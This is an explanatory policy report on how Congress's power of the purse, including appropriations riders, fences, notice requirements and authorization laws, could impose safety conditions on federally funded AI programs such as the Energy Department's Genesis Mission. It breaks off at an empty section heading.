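# Using Congress's Power of the Purse to Oversee Federally Backed Frontier AI Programs

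## What is the power of the purse, and how does money reach a federal AI program?

The power of the purse is Congress's constitutional control over federal spending. No agency may pay a salary, sign a contract or award a grant unless Congress has passed a law that supplies the money, and Congress can attach conditions to that money.

Several federal bodies spend that money on advanced AI. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Defense Department buys AI for military use, the National Science Foundation pays for university research, and the Commerce Department's small Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. When a program rests on an executive order and money that Congress appropriated for broader purposes, the terms of the money are an obvious place for Congress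 to set safety requirements. Whether that works depends on how federal money moves and who controls it at each step.

### The constitutional rule

Congress's power over spending comes from its lawmaking powers, many of them in Article I, section 8 of the Constitution, such as the powers to raise armies and to tax and spend for the general welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) says it is a common misconception that the power comes from the Appropriations Clause, in section 9. That clause is a limit, which allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", and it falls mainly on the executive branch. The President cannot use any constitutional or statutory authority to draw money that Congress has not appropriated. An executive order can therefore set up an AI program and assign work to it, but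 cannot fund it.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court considered what counts as an appropriation. A statute lets the Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, draw money from the Federal Reserve's earnings without asking Congress each year. The Bureau takes whatever its director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap that was about $734 million in fiscal 2022. Trade associations for payday lenders argued that this was not an appropriation because the agency chose its own amount and the arrangement never ended.

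The Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and designate its purpose. He pointed out that Congress had set the amount through the cap, and that the first Congresses often appropriated "sums not exceeding" a figure. The Constitution sets a time limit only for army money, at two years. The associations warned that the ruling would let Congress free every civilian agency from yearly control, and the majority answered that nothing in the Appropriations Clause forbids it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the clause requires real legislative control over where money comes from and where it goes.

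Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four members of the majority, also cited two centuries of later practice. One of her examples is a 1989 act that provided up to $135 million for whatever the Secretaries of Defense and Energy judged necessary for atomic energy defense. The Constitution thus requires very little of an appropriation. Congress may give the Energy Department one large sum for science and let it choose the projects. Tighter controls on an AI program, including safety conditions, exist only if Congress writes them into law.

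### Purpose, time and amount

Ordinary statutes supply some of the discipline that the Constitution leaves out. Three of them apply to nearly every appropriation:

- **Purpose.** Under the Purpose Statute, an agency may use an appropriation only for the objects for which Congress made it.
- **Time.** Under the Time Statute, money for a fixed period pays only for expenses that the agency properly incurs, or contracts that it properly makes, within that period. An agency cannot use this year's money for next year's salaries.
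- **Amount.** Under the Antideficiency Act, officials may not commit or spend more than the appropriation contains.

The standard reference on how these rules apply is GAO's *The Red Book*, published by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

The purpose limit leaves agencies some discretion. The Congressional Research Service explains that if Congress provides a single sum for several grant programs, the agency may choose how to divide it among them. By the same logic, money for a broad purpose such as scientific research can pay for AI work even if the act never mentions AI.

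Congress also defines a program's purpose in authorization laws. An authorization creates or continues a program and sets its rules, usually without providing money. An appropriation provides the money. Congress can do one without the other. For example, many Army Corps of Engineers projects have gone without federal funds for years after Congress authorized them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026).

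How long money remains available matters most for oversight. Annual money is available for one fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30. Multi-year money is available for a longer fixed period, often two or five years, and no-year money is available "until expended". Most money for federal AI programs is discretionary, meaning that Congress decides on it through appropriations acts, usually every year. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security, continues under permanent law until Congress changes that law.

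Discretionary spending stops if Congress does nothing, while permanent spending continues (Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price, *Appropriations Presidentialism*, 2025). An administration that wants to keep a discretionary program must therefore go back to Congress and bargain. Only about 30 percent of federal spending is discretionary, and nearly half of that goes to defense.

Money that stays available for years weakens this leverage, and the Energy Department has received a lot of it. From fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2025, the department received $105.2 billion on top of its regular annual appropriations. The part from the 2021 infrastructure law stays available until spent, and money from the 2025 budget reconciliation act lasts until dates between 2029 and 2034. A condition that covers only one year's regular appropriation does not apply to those balances.

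### From the budget request to the contract

President Trump sent his fiscal 2027 budget request to Congress on April 3, 2026. It included $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum technology, which would oversee the Genesis Mission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the administration proposed to move this money from unspent infrastructure funds instead of asking for new money. A budget request has no legal force, and Congress may ignore any part of it.

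The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then each divide discretionary spending into 12 annual bills, with a subcommittee for each. Subcommittee members can raise, cut or refuse a sum, or attach conditions to it, before anyone depends on the money. The House committee approved its Energy and Water bill on April 22 without the proposed transfer to the AI office. Omitting an office from a bill does not forbid the work, so the department may still pay for AI projects from any other appropriation whose purpose fits, unless Congress writes a prohibition into the act.

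The bill must then pass both chambers and either get the President's signature or survive his veto. After that, Congress needs a new law to set binding terms on the money. The fiscal 2026 Energy and Water act became law on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it funded. An explanatory statement usually accompanies the act and gives more detailed directions, which have the force of law only if the act adopts them.

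Once an appropriation becomes law, control passes to the executive branch. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, releases the money to the agency in portions, usually by quarter or by project. This step is called apportionment, and an agency cannot commit money that OMB has not apportioned. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* lists the transparency of apportionments among the subjects that Congress may want to legislate on or oversee.

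The agency then makes a spending plan, which splits the money among offices, laboratories and projects. Congress can require the agency to send it the plan, and members can question officials about it, but Congress probably cannot require that a committee approve it. The Congressional Research Service argues that once Congress has delegated a spending decision by law, it can take the decision back only by passing another law, though it may require advance notice or other procedures. For an AI program, a condition that the department report a safety test to Congress before spending is therefore legally much more secure than a condition that a committee chairman approve the spending.

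An agency obligates money when it legally commits to pay it, for instance by signing a contract with an AI company or adding work to a national laboratory's contract. The cash payment, or outlay, may follow in a later year. Because the government is already committed by then, a new condition will mostly affect money not yet obligated.

Committees have had more say over these later stages than the law alone gives them, because agencies have to return for money every year and have tended to take the committees' wishes seriously. Lawrence and colleagues describe this as soft power, which works because Congress can also deny funds or restrict them by statute. They also document how the second Trump administration has strained this arrangement since January 2025 by claiming authority to condition, delay or cancel spending on its own. While this continues, informal understandings are a poor basis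 for AI safety requirements, and terms in the text of the act matter more.

### When the annual bills are late

Congress seldom finishes its appropriations on time. It has passed at least one continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded for a limited period, in all but three fiscal years since 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). Between fiscal 1998 and fiscal 2025, agencies spent an average of 118 days, or until late January, under stopgaps before Congress completed the year's appropriations.

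Fiscal 2027 has followed the pattern. None of the 12 bills had become law when the Senate passed a stopgap by 90 votes to 6 on August 8 and the House agreed by 370 to 48 on September 1, according to the American Public Power Association, a utilities group. President Trump signed the stopgap the next day, and it funds the government through December 11, 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) sets out the usual terms. Agencies may continue their fiscal 2026 activities at the fiscal 2026 rate and "under the authority and conditions" of the fiscal 2026 acts. Any AI safety conditions or gaps in those acts therefore carry over. Agencies may not use the money to start or resume an activity that had no funding in fiscal 2026, and the Defense Department is subject to a more detailed ban that covers individual budget lines. Where an agency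 has a choice, it must take "only the most limited funding action".

Congress can depart from these defaults. The current stopgap carries over the fiscal 2026 act for the Commerce and Justice Departments and science agencies, but drops two of its provisions. Another section lets the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency spend faster on named construction projects by lifting one of the department's standing restrictions. The department and OMB must notify the appropriations committees within three days of each use. Budget staff call such exceptions anomalies. Congress could add an AI condition as an anomaly, but stopgaps depend on broad agreement and their drafters keep most policy disputes out of them. So a new rider (a policy restriction in an appropriations act) must normally wait for the full-year act.

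That wait can last the rest of the fiscal year, as it did in 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025, when Congress funded most or all of the government by continuing resolution and the previous year's terms stayed in force. The ban on new activities covers only money from the continuing resolution, so agencies can in some circumstances start new work with unspent funds from earlier years. A department with large no-year balances has more room to do this than one that relies on annual appropriations.

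At the end of November 2026, a second stopgap looked likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that both chambers still had work to do on the annual bills. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected a continuing resolution until February or March. The administration had reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. If no law passes by December 11, agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year. If a stopgap runs into February or March, the full-year acts will fall to the new Congress that convenes in January, and the House committee's April bill will expire with the current Congress. Supporters of an AI safety rider would then have to persuade a new set of members.

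### Which bill funds which agency

A rider usually belongs in the bill that funds the agency concerned. The main federal backers of advanced AI get their money from three of the 12 annual appropriations bills. The Energy Department receives about 80 percent of the money in its bill, while the National Science Foundation and CAISI share a bill with the Justice Department and the rest of the Commerce Department.

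| Federal body | Part in advanced AI | Annual appropriations bill | Fiscal 2026 act whose conditions apply through December 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Leads the Genesis Mission; funds the national laboratories and their supercomputers | Energy and Water Development | Public Law 119-74, division B |
| Defense Department | Develops and buys AI for military use | Defense | Public Law 119-75, division A |
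| National Science Foundation | Funds AI research, mostly at universities | Commerce, Justice, Science | Public Law 119-74, division A |
| Commerce Department, including CAISI | Tests AI models and develops standards | Commerce, Justice, Science | Public Law 119-74, division A |

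## How long can an AI program created by executive order last without its own law?

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order, and any later president can end it the same way. Until then, it can run for as long as agencies find money for it in appropriations that Congress made for broader purposes. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who directs the Mission, described it to Wilkinson as a decade-long endeavor (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). Ten years from the order's signing is November 2035, two presidential elections away, and no law requires a new president to continue the Mission.

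### What the order directs

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of Energy must build and run an "American Science and Security Platform". The President's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body.

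The Platform is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal scientific datasets and AI models trained on that data. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would test hypotheses and automate research. The order also describes future robotic laboratories where AI would direct physical experiments.

Most of the work came with a deadline:

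| Due date | Time after signing | Task for the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | 60 days | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | 90 days | Identify available computing, storage and networking resources |
| March 24, 2026 | 120 days | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| July 22, 2026 | 240 days | Review laboratories and factories that could run AI-directed experiments |
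| August 21, 2026 | 270 days | Seek to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 | One year, then yearly | Report to the President |

The Department of Energy had published 26 AI challenges for the Genesis Mission by mid-February, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). It also unveiled the Platform within the Mission's first year.

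The phrase "subject to available appropriations" occurs six times in the order, and the final section applies the same limit to the whole order. An official who skips a task for lack of money is therefore still complying, and Congress can stop any part of the Mission by refusing or restricting the money, without changing the order.

The order's protections are mostly about security. They cover classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of outside users. The order does not require the department to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to report accidents involving AI. The yearly report goes to the President through his science adviser and budget director, not to Congress. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so even the security rules depend on the President's supervision.

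### Where the President's authority comes from

An executive order is a directive from the President to executive branch officials, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains, and it cites the authority behind it. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize steel mills that faced a strike. The Supreme Court struck down the order six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading case on the authority behind executive orders. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

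Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the same case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. If Congress has done neither, the President acts in a "zone of twilight," where the result depends on the circumstances and inaction by Congress can sometimes invite him to act.

Trump's order opens with the standard reference to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute. This probably does not make it unlawful, because the order mostly tells officials how to use powers they already have. The Energy Department's statutes allow it to run national laboratories, buy supercomputers and fund research, and the order repeatedly confines agencies to what existing law permits. A president who wanted to force private AI companies to submit their models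 for testing would need much firmer support in statute.

Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy re-organization* (2025) argues that Congress did authorize the project, through section 50404 of the 2025 budget reconciliation act, which provided $150 million for AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies. The section is good authority for the partnerships, but Congress passed the act more than four months before the order, and the money covers only a small part of the work. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that most of the early money came from the department's regular annual appropriations or from funds for research that the laboratories direct themselves. The regular appropriations include about $8 billion a year for the Office of Science.

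The Genesis Mission can continue unless Congress legislates against it, because broad research appropriations already cover AI work. But Congress's silence does not add to the President's powers. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated long acceptance by Congress as a form of consent, as in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which upheld a president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran. By then, however, presidents had been settling claims against foreign governments for generations with Congress's knowledge, while the Genesis Mission is only a year old.

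The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology research societies, reported that the House Appropriations Committee strongly supported the Mission's goals but also directed the department to keep Mission projects within the original purpose of the programs that fund them. A committee direction is not law on its own, but a condition in the text of an act would be. A president who defied such a condition would be in the weakest position Jackson described, with only his constitutional powers to rely on, and those powers are slight for civilian science.

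### The first year

Funding began within weeks. According to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*, Gil told a House Science Committee hearing in December 2025 that the department was announcing its first $320 million in programs. The awards went toward building the Platform, and one of the programs was the American Science Cloud, a planned computing environment for researchers. At the hearing, Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, welcomed the Mission but said the administration's cuts to the department would damage it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that she complained that the administration had terminated billions of dollars in grants.

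The Energy Department then issued a call for research proposals worth more than $290 million. It drew over 5,000 submissions, about two and a half times as many as any earlier department solicitation, Gil told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In June the department also agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan.

In July, the Mission expanded well beyond the Energy Department to more than 15 contributing agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, counted 278 projects at that point. In October, the Energy Department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year total at 297 projects. One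 October project will simulate a fusion device that a private company is developing, and another will build a shared AI system to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously.

The $5 billion is a total of commitments, and each agency has to find its share in funds that Congress provides. The Energy Department's first $320 million and its call for proposals together come to a little over $600 million. Much of the rest belongs to agencies such as NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department. These agencies get their money from other appropriations bills, so a safety rider in the Energy and Water bill would normally not apply to their share.

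Companies have pledged computing and model access to the Genesis Mission, and around 70 organizations have joined its consortium. But Gil told Wilkinson in November 2026 that the program could not succeed at the scale he wants "without Congress making it their own", and said he had been pressing members for many months. By then, both chambers had rejected the administration's $1.2 billion request for an AI and quantum office, although the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a smaller sum for Genesis-related work. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the Mission.

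### What a later president could end, and what would remain

Revoking the order would immediately end the Mission as a national effort. The Secretary would no longer have to build the Platform, update the list of challenges or report each year. The science adviser would lose the coordinating role, and other agencies could drop Mission priorities from their next round of grants.

Signed awards would remain, because each is a legal commitment with its own terms. But the terminations Ross complained of show that an administration can review its predecessor's grants and cancel many of them, although it may have to defend the cancellations in court. A new president who disliked the Mission could do the same to its 297 projects, but award by award.

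The equipment and data would also outlast the order. The supercomputers belong to laboratories that long predate the Mission and have other uses for them. IFP notes that the 26 challenges draw largely on research already under way at the department's 17 national laboratories, so much of the science would probably continue under other names.

Unspent funds that Congress made available "until expended" do not lapse when a president revokes an order. But the appropriation, not the order, determines their purpose. If that purpose is scientific computing, a new energy secretary could legally spend the balance on climate models or nuclear simulation instead of the AI program.

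If the order ended, the Mission's rules on vetting and access would end with it, except where other laws require them, but the government would still have the trained models, computers and unspent balances. That would be bad for safety oversight. Conditions that Congress writes into the appropriation continue to apply to the money even if the president or the program's name changes.

### The fate of the 2023 AI order

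President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI lasted less than 15 months. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave tasks to dozens of agencies, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, Trump signed a second order telling officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's. The House Republican Policy Committee describes the second order as revoking or revising provisions that placed burdensome requirements on AI development.

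The strictest safety measure in the 2023 order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about their work, including the results of safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defense. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but had not completed it when Trump took office, and the requirement lapsed. The statute is still in force, but it allows presidents to collect this information without requiring them to, and Trump did not want to.

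The AI Safety Institute lasted in altered form, though Congress voted on neither its creation nor the later changes. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency with its own statute and budget. The institute tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and told the center to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

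CAISI is still small and has no law of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it through fiscal 2032. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that figure insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The committee also agreed to have the center assess trends in AI systems that conduct AI research autonomously.

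Two other parts of the 2023 order continued. One was a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started in 2024 to give academic researchers access to computing power and data. The committee voted 29 to 0 in the same session to make it permanent. The other was the network of chief AI officers that Biden's order required agencies to appoint. The Genesis Mission order calls on their council for support.

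An office had a good chance of surviving if it sat in an agency with its own statute and money and the new administration had a use for it. Safety duties that Biden had imposed on companies ended immediately. The Mission's laboratories and computing programs resemble the offices that had a good chance of surviving. Any safety practices that the Energy Department adopts voluntarily would be as vulnerable as the reporting rule was.

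### Efforts to write the Mission into law

Gil told Axios in June 2026 that the program needs two things to last: a bipartisan law turning the executive order into statute, and more money for science.

On December 2, 2025, eight days after the order, Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced H.R. 6360, the *GENESIS Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Its one operative sentence gives the order "the force and effect of law". The bill attracted two Republican cosponsors and no Democrats, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*. In July 2026 it was still with the House Science Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 6360 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no hearing or vote. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January.

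Other shows of support have been weaker or narrower. House Republicans wrote to the Energy Secretary in April 2026 (Rep. Wittman's office, *Letter to Secretary Wright in support of the Genesis Mission*, 2026), but their letter has no legal force. In July, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, introduced the Homestake AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026), the bill would create an Energy Department pilot program to collect and sequence genomes from unusual environments for use in AI-driven medical research. It would not codify the Mission, but it suggests that members of both parties are willing to write laws for particular AI projects at the department.

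Codifying the Mission would benefit the executive branch mainly by helping the program last longer. A later president could not revoke a statute and would have to run the program until Congress repealed or amended it, so laboratories, companies and foreign partners could plan beyond the next inauguration. However, an authorization alone would not supply money, and the current administration could no longer rewrite the Mission's structure on its own.

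An authorization law would let Congress set binding terms. Unlike most conditions in an annual appropriations act, these terms could apply to the whole program, including balances from earlier years and awards that other agencies make, if Congress wrote them that way. The law could require safety tests before the department releases a model or connects one to laboratory equipment, and it could require reports to the congressional committees as well as the President. The lapse of the 2023 reporting rule is a reason to make such terms mandatory, because a law that only allowed the department to run tests would leave the decision to each administration.

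Kennedy's bill would deliver the first of these benefits but almost none of the second. It would write the order into law unchanged, including the yearly report that goes only to the President and the clause that denies anyone enforceable rights. It provides no money and sets no safety conditions. Five of the order's six deadlines had passed by September 2026, and the bill would not replace them.

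In 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which would have authorized FASST, the Biden administration's plan for AI at the national laboratories. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill also required the department to set up a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks. Congress did not pass it, and FASST never got past planning, according to IFP. The Genesis Mission has since gone much further without such a law, using existing money and an executive order.

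That history weakens one argument for codifying the Mission, since it did not need a statute to start. But its director now says it needs Congress to grow, so members will have the most influence over safety terms while the administration is still asking for permanence and larger appropriations. If in 2027 the new Congress passes a one-sentence bill like Kennedy's, members who want safety conditions will have to seek them later, through annual riders or a separate law that the President could veto.

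## What kinds of condition can Congress attach to money?

No statute governs the Genesis Mission as a whole, so its binding terms come mostly from the acts that fund it. Congress writes such terms in a few standard forms, and nearly all of them appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9022* (2026), the Energy and Water spending bill for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill 34 to 25 on May 20, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (2026). The Congressional Research Service misdates the vote to April 22.

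H.R. 9022, which has not become law, sets safety and management conditions on the Energy Department's nuclear and construction projects. It does not mention AI, but an AI condition in the same bill would probably take one of the same forms.

### Flat prohibitions

The simplest condition forbids a use of money outright. Section 106 bars spending on a study of water supply at Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky. Section 311 bars using the bill's money to "finalize, administer, implement, or enforce" a 2024 rule on clean energy in new federal buildings. The rule would remain in force, but officials paid with that money could not work on it.

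An agency complies with a flat prohibition by doing nothing, and the prohibition ends when the money it covers runs out. Such a prohibition is usually weakest in how it defines the forbidden activity. Section 106 is hard to evade because it names one study at one dam. The laboratories could easily evade a ban on spending for "the Genesis Mission" by doing the same research under other names. A ban on training any model above a stated amount of computing power would be harder to evade, though a laboratory could train just below the limit.

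### Prohibitions with "unless" or "until"

Many prohibitions apply only if someone fails to meet a condition. This form suits a safety requirement because the agency can go ahead once it has done the safety work.

Section 303 is the closest thing in the bill to a safety condition on an advanced technology. It bars money for building high-hazard nuclear facilities "unless independent oversight is conducted by the Office of Enterprise Assessments" to ensure that the project complies with nuclear safety requirements. Those requirements already exist, but the department has no comparable regulation for AI models, so a similar condition on AI funding would have to set its own standard.

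Section 303 still leaves the department a lot of discretion. The reviewing office belongs to the department and is independent only of the people running the project. The section sets no minimum amount of oversight and does not require the office to conclude that the facility is safe. The department's own regulation determines which facilities count as high-hazard. A light review whose findings nobody acts on might satisfy the text.

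Section 304 requires independent cost estimates for construction projects above $100 million. Officials may not use the money to approve a project's budget and schedule, or to approve the start of construction, until the project has a separate estimate for that decision. The section also covers any guidance that replaces the current project-management order, so the department cannot avoid the requirement by renaming the order. But the department does not have to follow the estimate. It could receive an estimate of $900 million and approve a budget of $500 million.

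Section 305 requires "internal independent project management procedures" for grants and cooperative agreements above $100 million. The bill does not define the phrase, and an agency could probably meet the requirement by giving a second office in the same building a formal role. The threshold is also high for AI research, since October's larger Genesis awards averaged about $13 million.

Congress can also use a funding condition to require a computer safeguard. Section 503 prohibits using the bill's money to maintain a computer network unless the network blocks pornography, but it does not specify how well the filter must work.

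An "until" condition normally ends permanently once the required event occurs, as with a cost estimate. An "unless" condition can require something continuous, such as oversight throughout construction. For AI, Congress can choose between requiring one test before release and requiring monitoring for as long as the department uses the model.

Conditions are hardest to satisfy with paperwork alone when they depend on people outside the agency. Section 202 bars the Interior Department from choosing the discharge point for a California irrigation drain until it and the state develop a plan that meets state water standards approved by the Environmental Protection Agency. Section 504 blocks federal money for certain private storage sites for spent nuclear fuel until the host state, local governments and affected tribes formally consent. An AI condition that depended on an outside tester would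 likewise be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than section 303.

### Fences

A fence holds back part of an appropriation until the agency delivers something. H.R. 9022 gives the office of the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Civil Works $7 million, but the office may commit no more than 75 percent of it until the Assistant Secretary sends the appropriations committees a budget report and a work plan. The held-back money pays for the officials' own office, so they have a direct reason to finish the documents, while the Army Corps of Engineers can continue its much larger construction program.

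The fence releases the remaining 25 percent once the documents arrive, whatever their quality. It also has little effect until the office has spent most of the first 75 percent, which could take more than a year because the money is available until September 2028.

The wording also leaves unclear how much money the fence holds back. A fence on AI funds should avoid this by stating the dollar amount. The clause just before the fence reserves $1 million for improving communication with Congress, and the fence then limits initial spending to 75 percent of "such amount". The fence holds back $1.75 million if that phrase means the $7 million, but only $250,000 if it means the $1 million.

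### Minimum set-asides and ceilings

The words "not less than" make the $1 million for communication with Congress a minimum set-aside. The agency must reserve at least that much for the purpose, and the duty ends when the money expires. Relabeling existing work is the easy way to comply on paper. The Army office could spend the $1 million on staff who already answer members' letters, and a laboratory could count ordinary cybersecurity work toward a set-aside for AI safety.

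A ceiling instead limits how much an agency may spend on something. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, may spend no more than $11,662,000 on its commissioners' office. Agencies can try to get around a ceiling by paying for the same work from another account. The bill blocks this for the Army Corps by giving it $218 million for headquarters expenses and barring it from using any other appropriation in the same title for headquarters activities.

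A ceiling on the Genesis Mission would need similar protection and a definition of Mission spending. The bill's text funds the Energy Department's science programs with a single sum of $8.525 billion, and the only part it reserves is for program direction, which covers staff and management.

### Advance notice and required reports

Section 301(b) bars the Energy Department from making a grant or contract award of $1 million or more unless the Secretary notifies both appropriations committees at least three full business days ahead. The same rule covers public announcements of awards and letters terminating them. The notice must give the recipient, the amount, the source of the money and a brief description of the work, but it need not address safety. The Secretary only has to send the notice to comply. Congress cannot pass a law in three days, but a member can call the Secretary, ask for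 a delay or raise the award at the next hearing. Section 309 allows more time by requiring 30 days' notice before a Russian or Chinese citizen may enter the restricted areas of a nuclear weapons plant.

The committees would not learn of all Genesis work this way. The department must notify them of money it gives directly to a national laboratory only when the amount is $25 million or more. Research that the laboratories choose themselves and pay for out of overhead would probably require no notice. The Secretary may waive anything in section 301, including its limits on reprogramming, if compliance would pose a substantial risk to health, the environment, welfare or national security. The committees must then receive an explanation within three days. The waiver does not cover sections 303 to 305.

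A required report is weaker than a notice because an agency that reports late or vaguely doesn't automatically lose any money. Section 502(c) requires agencies to report every six months on the transfer authority they have used, and section 402(e) requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report unspent balances monthly. These reports give the committees evidence for the next year's bill. Congress can also fence money until an agency delivers a report, as it would for the Army office.

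### Lasting rules in authorization acts

An authorization act can impose a duty on an agency or a company no matter which appropriation pays for the work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, for example, requires a license for a commercial reactor regardless of who funds it.

Such a rule lasts until Congress repeals it or until an end date in the law. End dates are common. Sections 203 to 206 of H.R. 9022, for example, would postpone several for western water programs. Before carrying out the duty, the agency usually has to turn it into regulations or internal orders. It can comply on paper by starting that process and never finishing it, or by saying it lacks the money.

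### Which words bind the agency

*Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) is the leading case on why directions in a committee report do not bind an agency. The Indian Health Service ran a program in the Southwest for children with disabilities and paid for it from its general appropriation. Committee reports had discussed the program, but no statute mentioned it. When the Service ended it in 1985, families sued.

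The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Service. Justice David Souter wrote that an agency with a lump sum may decide how to divide it among the permitted uses, and that courts cannot review the choice under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging agency decisions. Committee reports about the money do not legally bind the agency, though Souter added that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations may face "grave political consequences". The Congressional Research Service explains that agencies have this freedom only where the statute contains no relevant restriction.

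Congress can make a committee document binding by adopting it in the act, and H.R. 9022 does this more fully for the Army than for the Energy Department. Section 102 requires the Army to allocate its money "solely in accordance with" the act and the accompanying report. For the Energy Department, section 301(d) adopts only the dollar figures in one table of the report, so the committee's direction on the purposes of Genesis projects, which FASEB reported, would have no legal force. It would be binding if the bill applied section 102's wording to the Energy Department.

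### How long a rider lasts and which money it covers

GAO's *Red Book* presumes that a provision in an annual appropriations act lasts only for that fiscal year. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Minis v. United States* (1841), finding it unusual for Congress to put a permanent rule in a temporary spending act. Congress can overcome the presumption with words about the future, such as "hereafter". Section 108 would stop the Army from banning lawful guns at its water projects. It applies from enactment "and each fiscal year thereafter", so it would outlast the rest of the act.

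Congress can also renew a one-year rider indefinitely, as it has done for decades with the California drain condition. A restriction on "the funds made available" by an act applies to those funds whenever they are spent. Nearly all of the $8.525 billion for science would remain available until spent, so a rider on it would still apply to any balance left in later years.

The current stopgap carries over riders from fiscal 2026, but they may lapse when it ends. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, stopgap funding for an activity ends once the full-year act becomes law, even if that act provides no money for the activity. If negotiators leave an existing rider out of the full-year act, that rider will not apply to the new money.

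The range of money that a condition covers depends on a few words, and the U.S. House of Representatives uses several versions in this one bill:

| Wording | Section | Money it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "made available in this title" | 303, 304, 305 | New money in the Energy Department's part of the bill |
| "made available by this Act" | 106, 311 | All new money in the bill |
| "in this or prior Acts or otherwise made available to the Department" | 312 | The Energy Department's new money, older balances and other funds |
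| "by this or any other Act" | 302 | Money from other acts as well, here for intelligence work in fiscal 2027 |
| "No federal monies" | 504 | Any federal money |

The nuclear safety condition in section 303 has one of the narrowest scopes in the bill. An AI rider that copied it would not apply to the department's unspent infrastructure money. The drafters can include older balances when they want to, as they did in section 312, which protects the overhead rates that universities and other grant recipients charge. The phrase "this or any other Act" widens the range of money a provision covers, but GAO does not read it as making the provision permanent.

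Congress often combines several spending bills into one law, with each bill as a separate division. The stopgap Congress passed in September provides that "this Act" inside a division means only that division. Under the same convention, an AI rider in the Energy and Water division would not apply to the National Science Foundation or CAISI, even if their money came from the same law.

### The House rule against legislating in a spending bill

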